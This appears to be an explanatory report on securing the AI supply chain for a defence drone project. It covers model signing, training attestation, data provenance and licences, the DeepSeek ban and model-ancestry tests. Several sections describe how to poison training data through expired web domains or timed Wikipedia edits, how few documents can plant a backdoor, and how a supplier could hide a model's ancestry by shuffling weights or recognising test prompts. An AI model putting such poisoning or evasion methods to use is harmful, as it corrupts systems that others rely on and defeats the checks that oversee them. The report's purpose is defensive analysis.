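Standard records for training runs are at an early stage. Sigstore has a separate project that produces SLSA records for models trained on GitHub's or Google's cloud platforms. Sharif has submitted a more ambitious proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, in which signed statements link the training data to each of the model's answers. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, not a standard. Sharif notes that no system in production signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version. Such signatures would help with the language model that writes the drone's reports, because the ministry could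 see which version wrote each report without receiving the weights. The ministry would still have to trust the AI company to name the version correctly.

### Proofs that do not rely on the trainer's word

Some processors contain a protected area that even the computer's administrators cannot enter. The hardware can sign a statement of which program ran there and on which inputs. *Atlas* (2025) uses this technology to record how a developer trains and handles a model. If the subcontractor fine-tuned the vision model in a protected area, it could not secretly use a different training program. The ministry would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead, and the hardware would not detect false training labels.

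Atlas does not yet coordinate protected environments across several computers; its designers leave this for future work. It might therefore suit fine-tuning a small vision model on one machine, but not training a large language model on thousands of processors.

Protected hardware could also restrict where a model runs, which would help if an enemy recovered a crashed drone. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on such a proposal by the company OPAQUE. The proposal's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

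Another approach is to repeat part of the training. The subcontractor saves intermediate versions of the weights, and an inspector picks some of them, reruns the training from each to the next saved version and compares the results. Suppose the subcontractor divides its training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies ten. The inspector would have to rerun about 205 segments, a fifth of the original computation, for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment were false, the inspector would have to rerun 900 for the same chance. This is a serious weakness because Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents, which a dishonest trainer could fit into very few segments.

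The inspector also needs access to the training data and, in practice, very similar hardware. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate a calibration file, their values differed from the published ones by a median of about 0.005 percent, and values from an Arm and an x86 processor also differed from each other. Training involves far more arithmetic, and each step builds on the last, so small differences can grow. Allowing for these differences also gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat.

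Cryptographic proofs remove the need to rerun the training or show anyone the data. The trainer first publishes a fingerprint of the dataset, which commits the trainer to those exact contents. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the stated calculation, run on that dataset, turns the parent model's weights into the new ones. The ministry can check the proof without seeing any of the images. Producing the proof takes many times as much computing power as the training, because it has to cover every multiplication and addition.

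*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to language models, so that a developer can prove which data batches and weight changes it used. The paper calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". Even a valid proof that the subcontractor trained on the committed images would not reveal that the labelling firm had marked some of the trucks as civilian cars.

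### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs just before publication, so the signature does not protect against earlier tampering. The catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that this copy came from NVIDIA, but a buyer needs a signature or hash from Meta to check whether Meta released the same weights.

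Other adoption is more tentative. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Red Hat offers its signing tool as a preview (*rh model signing*), and Sigstore still labelled its own tool alpha in October 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment by Google and the model hub Kaggle that signed models automatically under the uploader's identity. Automatic signing could reach far more developers because they would not have to learn anything new.

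Hugging Face lets developers sign the changes they make to a repository. However, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on its own "verified" mark. There appears to be no recent count of how many models on the site are signed.

Signatures are useful only if somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to enforce signature checks manually when their servers download models. Sigstore has a tool that adds the check automatically before a server starts running a model, and Red Hat includes the tool in one of its products.

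A prime contractor that refused every unsigned model would probably exclude much of what the public hubs offer. If the drone's original vision model has no signature, the subcontractor can hash the files when it first downloads them and sign the hashes itself, although this protects only against changes made after the download.

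## Documenting where training data came from

Training data often passes through several firms before anyone trains a model on it, and each firm usually knows only its own part of the history. Hosting sites often show no licence for a dataset, or the wrong one. Some of the largest image datasets are only lists of web links, so the images can change after the people who compiled the list have checked them.

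### From the survey flight to the training run

The subcontractor's images for the drone come from a public dataset, a survey company and the ministry. Different people know what happened at each step, and few of them will remember the details a year later.

| Step | What to write down | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Date, place, camera, height and weather; for web images, the address and download date | Survey company, ministry's flight crews, compilers of the public dataset |
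| Purchase | Seller, permitted uses, release delivered, hashes | Subcontractor's purchasing staff |
| Cleaning | Images removed and why; cropping and resizing; program and version | Engineer who ran the program |
| Labelling | Firm, country where the work took place, instructions, who labelled each batch, how often labellers disagreed | Labelling firm |
| Synthetic generation | Generating program and version, settings, terms of use | Engineer who generated the images |
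| Mixing | Share from each source, duplicates removed, images held back for testing | Engineer who assembled the set |
| Training | Hash of the final set and of the resulting weights | Training platform |

Cleaning a dataset can change what the model learns. Suppose an engineer's program deletes low-contrast images, including many snow scenes, and the model later misses trucks in snow. Nobody could find the cause by studying the finished dataset, because the relevant images are no longer in it.

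The subcontractor might fill that gap with synthetic images, which a program generates. If the program draws snow-covered trucks badly, the vision model learns the mistake, so the record should name the program as well as the images. The program developer's terms may also restrict what the subcontractor can do with the images. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined 3,916 public datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* and found that synthetic data is becoming common. In the text datasets, the amount of synthetic text rose from less than a thousandth of the amount from online encyclopaedias in 2020 to a tenth by 2024.

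Mixing sources can make the model's test score too high. The same photograph may arrive from both the public dataset and the survey company, and one copy may go into the training set and the other into the test set. Comparing hashes reveals exact copies but not cropped ones.

### Why data is harder to pin down than code

Unlike a software library, the ministry's footage has no numbered releases, and it grows with every test flight. An entry that reads "ministry flights" therefore refers to a different set of images each month, so the subcontractor should save a fixed copy before training and record its date.

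The subcontractor can hash each image in the frozen copy and then hash the list of hashes, as a signing program does for the files of a model. This is easy for 100,000 aerial photographs on one disk but much harder for a collection spread across several organisations, because there may be no single firm that can read all of it. Cropping an image changes its hash, so the record has to link each new version to the old one.

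A photograph's country of origin can mean where it was taken, where the dataset's compiler is based, or where somebody labelled it. Longpre and colleagues traced the datasets they studied to 659 organisations in 67 countries, counting only the datasets' creators. A ministry that wants to exclude a country has to specify which meaning of origin it is using. Excluding every aerial photograph taken over a hostile country, for example, would remove some of the most useful training images.

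### Web links whose contents change

Very large image datasets often contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Each developer downloads the images separately and may get different pictures from those the dataset's creators saw at the same addresses.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The researchers checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images in each for $1,000. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. The attacker could not edit the captions, but could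 put a picture of a military truck at an address whose caption describes a family car. The researchers found no sign that anyone was doing this.

Carlini and colleagues also examined Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when the snapshot program will reach an article can make a false edit just beforehand. Editors may correct the article within minutes, but the error stays in the snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of English articles this way, though in practice Wikipedia would probably block anyone making so many edits.

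For image collections, the main remedy is to publish a hash of each picture alongside its address, so that the developer's download program can discard any picture that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the compilers added hashes to six of the ten datasets. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program. Hashes help only if the download program checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

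Checking images against their original hashes rejects many usable ones, because most changes are harmless. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, for example. The 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who discarded every image that didn't match would lose two-thirds of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would save many of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

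A dataset compiler who waits years after collecting the links to compute the hashes may also hash a replacement image instead of the original. The drone subcontractor can avoid most of these problems by downloading its images once, inspecting them and keeping its own copy, but storing hundreds of millions of images is much less practical.

### The 2025 guidance from the security agencies

The US National Security Agency, as NSA (2025) announced on 22 May 2025, turned many of these remedies into official advice. It wrote *AI Data Security* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, partly for defence contractors. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) sets out measures that would apply to the drone's images roughly as follows:

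1. The compiler of the public dataset hashes every image, rechecks the links from time to time and certifies at publication that, to the best of its knowledge, the dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate.
2. The subcontractor checks the hashes when it downloads the images, looks for suspicious material and signs the dataset on arrival.
3. It stores the data in a signed database to which people can add entries but in which they cannot alter old ones. A cropped image becomes a new entry, and whoever made the change signs it.
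4. Before each training run, it verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database.
5. The developer of the original vision model provides assurances about its data sources and certifies that it used no data known to be compromised.

Such a database would let the ministry find out who changed an image and when, but not whether the original label was right. The developer's certificate is also weak protection against new attacks, since it covers only data already found to be compromised.

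The agencies suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples, but this made little difference in later experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Data gathered from the open web has no original version that a curator has checked, so there may be no trustworthy hash to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They recommend that organisations avoid web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it. A small drone firm could follow this advice for its own images, but probably not for the language model that writes its reports.

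### Missing and mistaken licences

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators and compared the creators' licences with those listed on three popular sites. The sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The researchers reduced the share without a licence to about 30 percent by searching papers and the creators' own pages.

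A wrong licence can be worse than a missing one, because it gives the user false confidence. The researchers classed 432 of the datasets as limited to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

Even the creator's licence may omit restrictions on the original material. Longpre and colleagues found that 33 percent of the hours in the video datasets they studied carried a non-commercial licence, but 99 percent carried a non-commercial restriction from at least one source, often because the videos came from YouTube or another website. The drone's public aerial dataset could have the same problem if its compilers used images from a mapping site.

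Licence conditions also disappear as developers build on one another's work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset for training vision models, has no declared licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models linked to it have one. For example, convnext-base-224, published under Facebook's account, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A subcontractor that checked only the model's licence would not notice that the dataset has none declared.

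In chains where every part had a licence, permissive terms reached the application 95.1 percent of the time. Terms from each category of stricter licence did so less than 7 percent of the time. Some licences written for AI models prohibit uses such as surveillance, and these prohibitions could matter a great deal to a defence buyer. Only 4.2 percent of the links from a model with such a licence led to an application that kept it.

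These figures describe labels and do not prove that anyone broke the law. Courts have not settled when training on a dataset requires the owner's permission, so a model may not always have to carry its dataset's terms. The chains also cover only models whose publishers name their training data, about 7.1 percent of those on Hugging Face. However, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its dataset lacked. Lawyers who investigated a few dozen popular datasets could therefore resolve the licensing question for many models.

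A dataset with a correct permissive label may still lack the documents needed to comply with its licence. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on the material to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found both in only 2.3 percent of 1,015 datasets with permissive labels. The subcontractor should save the licence text and notices when it downloads a dataset, or ask the creator for them if they are missing.

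### Datasheets, Croissant and other schemes

Several schemes record this information, for different purposes. A datasheet is written for human readers and covers why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, its intended uses, and who distributes and maintains it. Data cards cover similar ground in a more structured form. Either could record that the drone's images include little snow because of a cleaning program. Both become unwieldy when a developer combines hundreds of datasets, so Mahari and colleagues built a tool that automatically compiles the sources, creators and licences into a kind of bibliography.

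Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a format for programs. As *Croissant* (2024) explains, it adds a layer of description to existing files, so nobody has to convert the data. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can record the history of a whole dataset, a file or a single record. It links each item to its source, the process that produced it and the person or program responsible. In simplified notation, one batch of the drone's labels might look like this:

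```
labelled-batch-17   wasDerivedFrom      survey-images-2025
labelled-batch-17   wasGeneratedBy      labelling-job-17
labelling-job-17    wasAssociatedWith   labelling-firm
```

A program can follow these links to find every other batch from the same firm. Croissant can also express conditions of use in a form that programs can check. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* includes an extension for data cards, so a supplier can combine the two approaches.

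More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face have Croissant descriptions, according to the Open Data Institute. Hugging Face embeds the descriptions in its pages, so the number is poor evidence that dataset creators have recorded where their data came from.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, proposed eight provenance standards for whole datasets. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the standards cover who or what supplied a dataset, which earlier data it derives from, when and how it was made, what type of data it contains, who has legal rights in it, what privacy protection it needs, and which uses its creator intended or restricted. A company buying the survey images could use the standards as a short checklist. The standards body OASIS has developed them into a draft metadata format, which it opened for comment in May 2026 in its *Invitation to comment on DPS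 TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

The ISO/IEC 5259 series of international standards deals mainly with data quality, including how to measure it and how an organisation should manage it. A supplier could follow them carefully and still use images from a source the ministry distrusts.

| Scheme | Main reader | Smallest unit described | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or data card | People | Usually a dataset | Purpose, collection method, known gaps |
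| Croissant 1.1 | Programs | Single record | Tracing changes and checking conditions of use |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | People and programs | Dataset | Buying and selling data |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Managers and auditors | Depends on the measure | Quality and the process behind it |

For the drone, it would be sensible to record each batch's history in Croissant and the explanations in a data card. The AIBOM could then point to both. All of this helps only if the labelling firm records who labelled what.

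### Classified footage, outside labellers and the ministry's own data

A description of classified footage can be nearly as sensitive as the footage. An enemy could learn what the ministry has filmed from a data card that lists cameras, dates and vehicle types. The ministry could keep the full card on a classified network and give the prime contractor a short version with the same identifier. Engineers without clearance could then refer to the dataset without learning what it contains.

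It is harder to decide how to classify the model trained on the footage. The security agencies advise that AI output should generally have the same classification as the input data, but they do not explain how this applies to weights. As Courtney notes, attackers can sometimes use a model's answers to reconstruct parts of its training data or work out whether a particular item was in it. That is a reason to classify the weights as well. However, the ministry plans to fly those weights over enemy territory in a drone that may crash. It may be safer to leave the most sensitive images out of the training set, even if this makes the model less accurate.

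Labelling creates a different exposure because the workers have to look at the images. Even unclassified images, together with instructions on what to mark, reveal what the ministry wants to detect. A labelling firm may also pass work to people in other countries with whom the prime contractor has no agreement. The record should therefore include where the workers were and whether the firm used subcontractors. Slipping in some images whose correct labels the ministry already knows would help detect careless work, and might expose sabotage if those images included the vehicles an enemy would most want to hide.

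Even when workers follow their instructions perfectly, another user may be unable to combine the resulting labels with its own. Courtney reports that differences in labelling conventions and file formats can prevent one US military service from retraining or testing another's model. For example, the army might label a truck and its trailer as one vehicle while the navy labels them as two. Courtney proposes a shared DoD data platform with binding rules for data cards and labels. Until such rules exist, the labelling instructions should accompany the labels.

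Governments also lend their own data to contractors. Courtney describes a US Navy prize challenge that gave participants access to government datasets through the navy's software platform. If the ministry lends its test footage to the subcontractor, the model it receives will have learned from that footage. Deleting the images at the end of the contract does not remove their influence from the weights. The subcontractor could fine-tune the same model for another customer, who would benefit from the ministry's footage without seeing it.

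The ministry therefore needs a list of every model trained on its data, including intermediate versions, an agreement on who may use those models, and a record of which images it gave to each firm. DoD's testing manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so footage the ministry has lent to a firm is no longer suitable for testing that firm's model.

### Secret training data and its substitutes

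Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest AI companies keep their records of where training data came from secret, so this information will often be missing for the models that people use most.

A developer can make a reasonable case for keeping details of its training data secret. Choosing and cleaning data is expensive, and competitors could copy a published method. Some data sellers demand confidentiality. Disclosure can also help attackers. In the work by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker used the published list of links to find expired domains to buy.

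Fear of lawsuits is another motive for withholding the records. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. As Jewitt and colleagues recount, the court had found that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. A ministry has little reason to accept this motive, because legal trouble at the AI company could interrupt a service the drone depends on. The other arguments better justify keeping the records from the public than keeping them from a customer who promises confidentiality.

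**Attestations.** Customers could ask for signed statements about particular datasets. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contracts could also require suppliers to keep supply-chain records internally and answer questions about them. Customers would have to trust that the records exist and are good enough, although contract law and penalties for false claims to the government would discourage lying. The questions would need to be specific, because a vague answer such as "We source our data responsibly" is nearly worthless, whereas an investigator could later disprove a claim such as "no firm in country X supplied or labelled any of these images".

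An independent assessor could inspect the records and a sample of the data under a confidentiality agreement. This would be stronger evidence than the developer's word alone, but the assessor would see only what the developer provides. A fingerprint of the dataset, published before training, would stop the developer from substituting a cleaner version for the inspection. The assessor would still have to sample from trillions of words of text and could easily miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

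The developer could show its records only to cleared government officials, who could compare the names of data suppliers with classified intelligence that a commercial assessor would not have. The prime contractor would learn only whether the ministry had approved the model. This arrangement suits a large buyer such as DoD. A smaller allied ministry might lack both the staff to examine the records and the bargaining power to see them, and would then have to decide whether to rely on the American review.

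## Banned suppliers and tests of a model's ancestry

US law bars the military and its contractors from using AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but does not mention models that other firms build from DeepSeek's models. Tests can often identify a lightly fine-tuned copy of a known model, though they become less reliable as the supplier alters the copy further. In 2026 DoD also excluded a US company, Anthropic, after the two failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's models.

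### Two bans in section 1532

The ban is section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section, as given in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the secretary of defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from DoD's systems and devices. Contractors had the same 30 days to stop using it in their work on DoD contracts.

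Covered AI is any AI, or "successor" AI, developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that backs it. The definition also covers AI developed by any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20 percent. A model's files do not show who owns shares in its developer, so a contractor has to check the developer's ownership as well as its name.

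A weaker rule applies to "covered artificial intelligence companies". These are firms that produce or provide AI and meet at least one of three conditions:

- The firm is on the US Department of Commerce's Consolidated Screening List or on DoD's list of companies linked to the Chinese military.
- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under the ownership, control or influence of one of those countries, without safeguards that satisfy DoD.

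The act required the secretary only to consider excluding such a company's AI if he determines it poses a national security risk. If he issues guidance excluding it, contractors must stop using it on DoD contracts too. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, run their businesses from China and would probably meet the second condition. Even so, a contractor that uses Qwen on a DoD contract breaks section 1532 only if the secretary's guidance excludes it.

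The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and the law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) describe the ban more broadly, treating AI from the four countries as already prohibited. A contractor that followed them would give up more models than the law requires. That could still be a sensible precaution, since the secretary's guidance might leave little time to find replacements.

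The secretary can waive either ban case by case if he finds a waiver necessary for scientific research, for testing and evaluation that national security requires, for military operations such as counterterrorism, or for mission-critical functions. He must then take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk.

The act does not mention subcontractors. If the drone's vision software contained a DeepSeek model, the drone would still be unacceptable, because delivering it would put covered AI into a DoD system. It is less clear whether anyone breaks the law when an employee of the labelling firm asks DeepSeek's chatbot to translate the labelling instructions. Freshfields expects that even firms far down the supply chain will have to certify that they comply, and warns that a false certification could violate the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

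### Models that other firms derive from a banned one

Suppose a US firm downloads DeepSeek's open weights, fine-tunes them on aircraft repair manuals and sells the result under its own name. Whether section 1532 covers the product depends on who "developed" it. The argument that DeepSeek did seems stronger, at least if the fine-tuning was light. Light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so anyone who runs the product is running something very close to DeepSeek's model, including any backdoor that survived the fine-tuning. The US firm could argue that it developed the product itself, and that Congress could have written "derived from" if it had wanted to ban derivatives.

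It is unclear whether "successor" covers any model descended from DeepSeek's or only DeepSeek's own later versions. The phrase "developed by" also applies to the successor, which suggests that Congress meant the latter. Freshfields notes that the term raises potentially complex questions about how far the ban extends.

The case for a ban is even weaker with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The new model contains none of the other model's weights, so the US firm developed it in the ordinary sense. The model could still pick up unwanted behaviour from DeepSeek's answers, such as evasiveness on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

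The table applies the wording to six products. The uncertain entries are interpretations, because the text does not mention fine-tuning or distillation.

| Product | Does section 1532 bar it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model, running on a contractor's own computers | Yes |
| Llama, a US model, as fine-tuned and published by DeepSeek | Yes, because DeepSeek developed this version |
| DeepSeek's model, compressed by a US firm | Almost certainly |
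| DeepSeek's model, fine-tuned by a US firm | Probably, though a court could disagree |
| A US firm's model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not |
| Qwen, fine-tuned by a US firm | Only if guidance covers Qwen, and then with the same doubt about fine-tuning |

### Earlier bans on Huawei equipment and Chinese chips

Congress had already banned other Chinese technology from the defence supply chain. Section 889 of the authorisation act for fiscal 2019 covers telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies. It goes further than section 1532 in barring the government from contracting with a firm that uses the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. Under section 1532, a drone maker's marketing department could use DeepSeek to write advertisements, as long as nobody used it on the DoD contract.

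The act for fiscal 2023 bans products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. Congress gave industry five years to prepare, until December 2027, whereas contractors had 30 days to stop using DeepSeek. A firm may be able to replace a chatbot in an afternoon, but 30 days is very short if it first has to find out which of its suppliers' products contain a DeepSeek model.

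The origin of physical goods can be hard to see too. Other firms have put their own brand names on equipment from Chinese camera makers. But an inspector can open a camera and look at its parts, and a chip remains the product of one factory. A model has no such parts, and a US firm can change all its weights in a few hours of fine-tuning. A ban on AI from a particular company therefore needs a rule on how much change makes a model a different product, and section 1532 does not contain one.

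### Chinese open-weight models under other names

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. This matters especially in defence, because a contractor that needs a model for a disconnected network or a drone cannot rely on an online service and must obtain the weights. The best free weights often come from companies that the secretary could exclude. Many of the contractor's suppliers face the same choice, and some may not say which model they started from.

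In March 2026 the US company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software, without announcing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this after a user noticed "kimi" in a technical identifier. Moonshot said the use was authorised. A defence contractor that relied on Cursor's announcement would have taken Composer 2 for an American model.

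An earlier case also involved an undeclared Chinese parent model. In 2024 three developers in the United States published Llama3-V, a model for images and text, as their own work. Its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters on bamboo strips, which the Chinese team had trained its own model to do using unpublished data. Two of the three developers apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

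Both discoveries depended partly on luck. Cursor had left the parent model's name where a customer could see it, and the Chinese team had trained its model to do something unusual. A defence ministry needs tests that also work when a supplier is more careful.

### Comparing weights

The ministry can compare the weights of the drone's vision model directly with those of a suspected parent. The tester first checks whether the two models have the same architecture, then pairs each weight with the one in the same position in the other model and calculates how closely the two sets correlate.

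Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately have almost no correlation between their weights, even if they learned from the same images and perform equally well. A fine-tuned model's weights remain very close to its parent's. The tester should also compare the weights of a few unrelated models of the same architecture to see how much correlation arises by chance.

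A supplier can hide the match between its model and the one it was derived from by shuffling the units within a layer, which have no natural order, and rearranging the next layer to fit. The model will give the same answers, but a position-by-position comparison will find little similarity. The tester can counter this by searching for the order in which the two models match best, which takes more computing power.

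Merging two models by averaging their weights leaves a weaker trace of each parent. Distillation leaves no trace of the original model in the new model's weights, because those weights started from different random numbers or from another model.

The tester also needs to know which models to compare with. If the subcontractor has declared the wrong parent, a poor match will show that something is wrong but not which model the subcontractor used. The ministry would therefore need a library of likely parents, including DeepSeek's models. Storing those on a DoD system for this purpose appears to require a waiver, and the testing and evaluation exemption would fit.

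### Comparing answers

With the language model behind the API, the ministry can only send text and study the replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that works under these conditions. It relies on a fine-tuned model usually behaving more like its parent than like unrelated models. A simplified version has five steps:

1. The tester chooses a suspected parent and several control models that have no connection with the supplied model.
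2. The tester prepares random fragments of text, say 200, as prompts.
3. Each model predicts the next word of every fragment.
4. The tester counts how often the supplied model's prediction matches that of the suspected parent and of each control.
5. The tester calculates whether the suspected parent's lead over the closest control is too large to be a coincidence.

The controls are essential because all language models have learned similar things. Nearly all of them will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Suppose the counts are as follows:

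| Model compared with the supplied one | Matching predictions out of 200 | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected parent | 130 | 65.0% |
| Control A | 104 | 52.0% |
| Control B | 97 | 48.5% |
| Control C | 91 | 45.5% |

The suspected parent leads Control A by 13 percentage points. To judge whether that is a lot, the tester assumes for a moment that both have the same true match rate. The best estimate of that rate is the average, 58.5 percent. The tester then divides the lead by the amount of variation that 200 prompts would normally produce:

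```
z = (0.65 - 0.52) / sqrt(0.585 × 0.415 × (1/200 + 1/200))
  = 0.13 / 0.0493
  = 2.64
```

If the true rates were equal, a lead this large would occur by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. The tester can therefore conclude that the supplied model resembles the suspected parent more than it resembles any control. (The calculation treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts, which is a simplification.)

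A tester who tries many suspected parents will eventually find a match by chance. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of suspects. With ten suspects and a permitted rate of 5 percent, the limit for each is 0.5 percent, and this result just passes. With 20 suspects it would fail. If the tester used 1,000 prompts instead of 200 and the match rates stayed the same, z would rise to 5.9 and the result would pass with either number of suspects.

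The choice of controls can change the test's result. Two excellent models may agree because both are usually right, so the controls should be about as capable as the suspected parent. Such controls are hard to find in late 2026, because few open-weight models from outside China are as good as the leading Chinese ones. A positive result also cannot show which model came first, or rule out that the supplied model and the suspected parent both derive from a third model.

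In tests on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships the method reported were real (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships (its recall). It missed the rest even though nobody had tried to hide them. The leading open-weight models are many times larger than those tested.

As with backdoor detectors, most alarms would probably be false if a ministry tested all its suppliers. Suppose half the pairs in a benchmark are related, and the test has 85 percent recall and 92.5 percent precision. It then raises a false alarm on about 7 percent of unrelated pairs. If only 20 of a ministry's 1,000 supplied models derive from a banned parent, the test will find 17 of them and raise about 68 false alarms. The test is more useful for deciding which suppliers to question than for proving that one has lied.

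*Stemma* (2026) presents a later test for supplied models that return only text. The tester needs the suspected parent's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next word, to construct prompts that help reveal the supplied model's ancestry. Anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can compute these scores. The test allows for ordinary changes to the model and to how the supplier runs it, but assumes that the supplier has not adapted either to evade detection. A supplier that wanted to hide its model's ancestry could recognise the test prompts and answer them differently.

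Both tests are meant to detect whether a model was derived from an existing one. The 2025 results apply to relatively light changes such as fine-tuning, and heavier retraining makes the derived model's answers less like its parent's. A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher but learned to imitate its answers, so a test that compares answers could indicate a relationship that section 1532 probably does not cover.

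### Planted fingerprints

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, such as the name of a particular flower in response to a meaningless string of letters. If a competitor's model gives the same answer, that model almost certainly derives from the developer's. This is a harmless backdoor, and like other backdoors it may survive fine-tuning.

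Planted fingerprints mainly help developers who want to protect their own models. DeepSeek has no reason to tell DoD its secret prompts, if it has any. But a ministry could ask its own suppliers to fingerprint models trained on ministry data. It could then check whether a subcontractor had sold a version of the drone's vision model to someone else. A fingerprint for a vision model would be a special image instead of a string of letters.

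A model can also carry accidental fingerprints, like Llama3-V's ability to read bamboo strips. Asking a model who made it is much less reliable. Models learn to answer that question from training text, which may contain other models' answers, and a supplier can easily change the reply.

In the table below, only the 80 to 90 percent is a measured result. The other entries follow from how each test works.

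| Test | What the tester needs | After light fine-tuning | After heavy retraining or merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | Clear match | Weaker match | No match |
| Comparing answers | The supplied model's answers and a copy of the suspected parent | Finds 80 to 90 percent | Less reliable | May find a resemblance |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret prompt | Probably survives | May disappear | Probably disappears |

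### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

The best-known exclusion of an AI supplier, Anthropic, involved a disagreement over the terms on which DoD could use its Claude models. An ancestry test would not have helped, because nobody disputed that Anthropic, a US company, had developed them.

The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. DoD granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for defence users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 DoD told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic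 agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If he refused, Hegseth said, DoD would designate the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March DoD formally made the designation under two procurement laws and gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

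Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page memo setting out DoD's reasons that restrictions beyond those in the law gave Anthropic a veto over military operations, and that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that Anthropic had made statements to the press and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects that complaint with the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told DoD before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

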